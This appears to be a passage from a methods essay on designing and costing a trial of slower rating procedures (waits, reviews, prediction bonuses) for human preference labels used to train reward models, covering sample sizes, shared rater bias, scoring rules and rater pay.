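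Some evidence supports the specific check. McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues, in *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether web pages were relevant to a search. Individual workers agreed with the official assessment 65% of the time, and 80% of the time when they also had to paste in two or three sentences supporting their answer for the same five cents. Experienced workers took no longer with the extra step. But Mechanical Turk workers choose their own tasks, so the requirement may have put off careless people as well as making others more careful.

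The labelling team should count everyone it assigned to a group, including those who quit because the wait annoys them. It should also randomise separately within each company that supplies raters. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons from NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that one supplier's raters often called a response "better" or "much better", while another's more often said "slightly better". The second supplier handled only the multilingual prompts, so the prompts could also explain the difference.

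A week later, each rater sees ten of her earlier pairs again, hidden among new ones and with the sides reshuffled. Two weeks after that, she sees them once more. Everyone uses the ordinary screen both times. If the review group got its prompt again, its answers might match only because the prompt had the same effect twice. For a similar reason, *LLMAdBench* (2026) used the same screen to compare advertisements in chatbot responses with and without a label, so any difference came from the label.

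### What each result would mean

If the blank wait raises self-agreement as much as the visible wait does, raters probably benefited from a rest or a slower pace, and an ordinary break might work as well.

A rise in self-agreement could still have more than one explanation, so the team should also look at which responses people chose.

| Explanation | Choices in the first session, compared with the ordinary group | Choices later, on the ordinary screen | Self-agreement |
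|---|---|---|---|
| Less noise | The same response leads on most pairs, usually by more | Like the ordinary group's | Higher |
| Recovered preference | A different response leads on some pairs | Still different | Higher |
| Compliance | Many changes after a prompt, even a pointless one | Like the ordinary group's | No higher |
| Mere change | A different response leads on some pairs | Like the ordinary group's | No higher |

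To detect whether raters change their answers just because they are asked again, the team can make one prompt in ten a decoy, such as "Count the commas in each response, then give your final answer". If Ruth changes her answer as often after counting commas as after finding the sentence the tenant should act on, she is probably changing it because she was asked again.

Even if a change lasts, the procedure may have created the new preference rather than recovered one the rater already held, as market prices seem to have done in Tufano's experiment with the vinegar drink. The case for recovery is stronger if the visible wait and the neutral review move raters towards the same response, since they work in different ways. At the end of the last session, the team should show each rater some pairs on which her answers differed, explain how she gave each answer, and ask which she stands by.

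That last question also helps the team avoid rejecting a good procedure. Suppose the wait leads Ruth to notice response A's sympathy and pick A. A week later, on the ordinary screen, she is drawn to B's numbered list and picks B. Her self-agreement falls, so the wait seems to have changed her answer without improving it. If she then says she stands by A, the ordinary screen is the problem, and the team should keep the wait.

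### How many pairs to repeat

The best available baseline for self-agreement is the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Suppose the team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of repeated pairs it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ at 0.68 and p₂ at 0.75, this gives about 650. But the formula treats every pair as independent, and ten pairs from one careless rater provide less information than one pair from each of ten raters. If each rater repeats m pairs and the correlation between a rater's results is ρ, the team must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the team needs about 1,230 pairs per group, from 123 raters.

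Nobody has measured this correlation for chatbot comparisons, so the team should estimate it in a pilot. Asking each rater to repeat more pairs helps less than one might expect. If each rater repeated 20 pairs, the team would still need 94 raters and about 1,880 repeated pairs per group.

Five groups of 123 raters would repeat 6,150 pairs in total and label each one two more times, which adds 12,300 labels. At 50 cents a label, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in an example, the extra labels would cost $6,150, before paying for the waits and reviews. If a fifth of raters drop out before the last session, the team has to start with 154 per group. If the team compares all four procedures with the ordinary screen, one of them could easily look better by chance. A stricter significance level that allows for four comparisons raises the requirement to about 1,750 pairs per group.

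For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session. For an important dataset, they suggest repeating 20% to 30% after one or two weeks. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person to estimate an individual's consistency. The trial can use fewer repeats per person because it compares groups.

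### What a slower label has to achieve

If an ordinary label takes a minute, a 30-second wait raises its cost by half, so the budget for 100 labels with the wait would cover 150 without it. The wait is worth adding only if it improves the data more than the 50 extra labels would.

Suppose each label matches the rater's settled preference with probability p, and errors are independent. Out of n labels, the number of correct ones exceeds half by n(p − 0.5) on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). When n is large, the chance that the majority is right depends on the ratio of these two numbers. The square of the ratio is n times

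(p − 0.5)² / (p(1 − p))

This measures how much each label is worth. At p = 0.80, it is 0.56. A label that costs 50% more has to be worth 0.84, which requires p to be also about 0.84.

Other procedures have different break-even points. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, raters took 419 seconds per pair to make a plain choice and 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. Raters in a study by He and colleagues took about six times as long when they also recorded an explanation.

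| Procedure | Cost compared with a plain choice | Probability each label needs, up from 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Marking passages | 1.09 times | 0.81 |
| 30-second wait on a one-minute task | 1.5 times | 0.84 |
| Wait that doubles the time | 2 times | 0.86 |
| Recorded explanation | About 6 times | 0.94 |

Marking passages would be worthwhile even if it brought only a tiny improvement, while recorded explanations would have to remove most errors to be worthwhile. These figures exclude any other use for the passages or explanations.

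The approximation is poor for a handful of labels on a single pair. A majority of three ordinary labels is right with probability 0.90. Two slow labels, with a coin flip if they disagree, are right no more often than one, so to match that, each would need a probability of 0.90 rather than 0.84. The 0.84 figure is suitable for a reward model that learns from thousands of labels on similar pairs.

The trial could also miss an improvement large enough to justify the wait. Raters give their later answers on the ordinary screen, so if their preferences don't change, those answers are right only 80% of the time, however accurate the first ones were. If the wait raises the accuracy of the first answers to 84%, self-agreement rises from 68% to only about 70%, and detecting that would take roughly 12,000 repeated pairs per group. For self-agreement to reach 75%, the first answers would have to be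 right about 92% of the time, which is a lot to expect from a 30-second wait.

With the third session, the team can use only the pairs on which a rater's two later answers agree. Those answers are right 94% of the time, which makes them a better standard for comparison, and about 5,500 pairs per group would then be enough. A smaller trial could still rule out large benefits, but finding no significant difference with 1,230 pairs wouldn't show that the wait isn't worthwhile.

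### When every rater makes the same mistake

The cost calculation assumes raters make errors independently. Suppose response A is better but B looks more thorough, so each rater picks A only 40% of the time. Buying more ordinary labels then makes the result worse, because a majority of 15 raters picks A only 21% of the time. If a wait raises each rater's chance of picking A to 60%, ten delayed labels, which cost the same as the 15 ordinary ones, give the right result 73% of the time.

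The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* may have shared a bias towards longer documents. They preferred the better of two legal documents in 70.3% of 300 comparisons. The researchers then had an AI model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the better one, and 12 of the original lawyers compared this new version with the better document. They preferred the better document only 43.7% of the time. The longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, so the change may not be purely bias. But if it is mostly bias, asking more lawyers would not help, and allowing up to 20 minutes per comparison did not help either.

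A procedure can also introduce a shared bias. If the specific check always requires raters to identify the sentence the tenant should act on, they may come to favour lists. Their answers would then agree more with their own later answers and with each other's. High agreement across a group is therefore weak evidence of good labels. *LLMAdBench* split its labels randomly in half and got nearly the same overall preferences from each half, with a reliability of about 0.97. The group result is repeatable, but a bias common to all the raters would be too.

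### Paying raters to predict their later answers

Ruth may know which of her answers are shaky. After she picks A, the screen could ask: "If you saw this pair again next week, how likely is it that you would choose the same response?" The team could then pay her according to how good her prediction was, using a quadratic scoring rule:

bonus = $1 × (1 − (m − q)²)

Here q is the probability she states, and m is 1 if her later answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability of a match is p, her expected bonus in dollars is

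p(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Ruth can't change the first two terms if her later answer is beyond her control. The last term is a penalty for stating anything other than what she believes, and it disappears only when q equals p. A rule that pays the most on average for stating one's true belief is called proper. If she thinks she has a 70% chance of repeating her answer, she earns 79 cents on average by saying 70%, 75 cents by saying 90%, and 70 cents by saying 100%.

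The argument fails if Ruth can control her later answer. She could say 100%, write down "tenant: A" and pick A again next week to earn a guaranteed dollar. She would earn just as much by saying 0% and then picking B. Hiding which pairs will return makes notes less useful, but she doesn't need notes if she follows a rule such as "always pick the shorter response". Following the rule would still earn her a dollar, while an honest rater with a 50% chance of matching her first answer expects only 75 cents.

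Even if Ruth doesn't plan to cheat, she may remember predicting 90% and feel that she ought to match it. Her prediction would then influence the outcome, an effect studied in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). For the trial, the simplest precaution is to ask only some raters in each group for predictions and see whether asking changes their self-agreement.

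The payment date matters too. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that a proper rule can stop rewarding honesty if the payment date depends on the outcome and the forecaster prefers money sooner. Suppose the team pays bonuses for matches immediately but pays those for mismatches only after the third session, and Ruth values the delayed money at 80% of its face value. If she believes she has a 70% chance of matching, her best answer is 74%. Paying every bonus on the same day avoids this. The rule also assumes that Ruth cares only about her average bonus. If she dislikes risk, she may move her answer towards 50%, where the bonus is 75 cents whether or not she matches.

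Using another rater's answer also keeps the outcome out of Ruth's control. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) uses a rater's report to calculate how likely another rater is to give each answer, then scores those probabilities against the other rater's actual answer. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that a rater gets the best expected score by being honest if everyone else is. But raters could also all agree to pick the longer response. And if Ruth has unusual taste, the team learns little from the other rater's answer about whether she would repeat her own.

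*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) also uses a bet on other people, but to make people find out what they themselves want. In its market research design, people first bet on the average price that others will say they would pay for a new product, and then say what they would pay themselves. If people's tastes overlap, learning what you think of the product helps you guess what others will think, so a large enough bet will get people to take the trouble to learn. On a rating screen, before choosing a response herself, Ruth would guess how many other raters will pick A, which would give her a reason to read both responses.

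The bet may still fail to make anyone read. If Ruth expects the others to click without reading, she gains little by reading carefully. Camara and colleagues show that no design can rule out such equilibria in every case. Their method also relies on people sometimes having to buy the product, whereas Ruth never has to use response A. The price is drawn at random, and anyone who said they would pay at least that much buys at that price, so nobody gains by misstating what the product is worth to them.

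### Sending only close calls to slow review

Slow review costs less if the team uses it only where errors are common. The team could limit it to pairs on which raters disagree, answers that Ruth gives less than a 70% chance of repeating, or "slightly better" answers, which people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated less often.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 pairs are close calls, and that 100 of those and 70 of the other 700 are mislabeled. If a review fixes half the errors it covers, reviewing every pair would correct 85 labels, or about one for every 12 reviews. Reviewing only the close calls would correct 50, or one for every six. The advantage could be larger in practice, since wrong labels on close pairs did the most damage in Wu's reward models.

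Many close calls are close because the responses are about equally good, and rereading them won't produce a preference. Reviewing only the close calls also misses confident mistakes, such as approving a fluent response with an invented legal deadline. The team should therefore review a random 5% of the confident labels as well, to estimate how many errors it is missing.

Someone other than the original rater could review the answer. McDonnell and colleagues showed a second worker the first one's answer and supporting excerpt. Reviewers corrected 82% of the errors and introduced no new ones. One judge and one reviewer together were right 85% of the time, about as often as five ordinary judges combined. However, those judgements could be checked against an official answer. The tenant's question has none, so a second rater who replaces A with B may just have different taste.

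Routing sends harder pairs to review, which makes slow labels look worse than they are. To measure the effect of review, the team has to identify the close calls first and then send a random half of them to review. It should identify them from other raters' earlier labels. If it used answers from the trial, a wait that made Ruth more confident would also change which of her pairs counted as close.

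### First answers, "no preference" and pay

If a rater changes an answer after a review, the software should keep both answers, the time of each, and the prompt the rater saw. If it stores only the final answer, the team can't tell which raters changed their answers.

With both answers, the team can check which one Ruth gives a week later on the pairs where she switched. If the review only made her choose again with the same noise, her later answer should match the first and the final answer equally often. If the first answers were right 80% of the time and the final ones 90%, her later answer should match the final one on about 62% of these pairs. Remembering the final answer would also make her match it more often, so the two-week gap before the last session is useful.

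Published labelling guidelines disagree about whether raters should be allowed to express no preference. *JudgmentBench* did not allow ties, to get the most information from every vote. Wang and colleagues also left out an "equal" option, though their raters could say that neither response was valid. Three to five people rated each pair. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. For reward model training, they also excluded pairs whose ratings averaged to a tie.

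This filtering probably explains part of the dataset's very high agreement between raters, a weighted kappa of 0.89. When five people make a two-way choice, at least three will always agree, even if they all click at random. The filtering also removes pairs on which people have conflicting preferences, along with pairs that someone misread.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it. A forced choice can reveal a slight preference, but it also records random answers as preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who could answer "about the same" did so in 148 of 821 judgements. The screen should have separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't decide", because only the first is a judgement about the responses.

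Every group in the trial needs the same buttons. The rater who flips a coin on 64% of pairs has a self-agreement of 68% when she must choose. If she can click "can't decide" on those pairs and the team excludes them, her self-agreement rises to 100%, though her preferences haven't changed. If the team instead counts "can't decide" as an answer, a rater who always clicks it would also look perfectly consistent. The team should report how often raters used each button alongside their self-agreement.

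Instructions should also specify whose preference to record. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a dataset from five countries, raters were told to follow their own opinion rather than an outside standard. Without such an instruction, Ruth might answer for herself on Monday and for the tenant on Thursday, and the team would mistake the change for noise.

Raters' working conditions mostly set a maximum time for each task. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a newspaper report about a woman who rated Google's AI products and had dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each. Adding a wait to the interface would make such a target harder to meet unless the employer changed the target too.

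Pay per label has the same problem. If Ruth earns 40 cents for a one-minute label, she makes $24 an hour. A 30-second wait reduces that to $16 unless the rate rises to 60 cents. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes an AI trainer in Britain who earned $15 an hour for 36 hours of work but nothing for another 12 hours of training. This reduced his pay to $11.25 an hour, below the minimum wage. Raters who lose money during a wait have a reason to hurry through the rest of the task, so the trial would measure the effect of the pay cut as well as the wait.

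Paying only for consistent answers causes a different problem, because it gives raters an incentive to pick a simple rule and stick to it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) asked people whether, after three different lengths of time, a chatbot should look something up again or answer from what it already had. Anyone who gave more than two illogical sets of answers in a survey of 20 conversations received no pay. Someone who clicked "look it up" every time would have passed. Ruth would have a similar incentive if her pay depended on agreeing with her earlier answers, but not if she were paid by the hour, including the waits.
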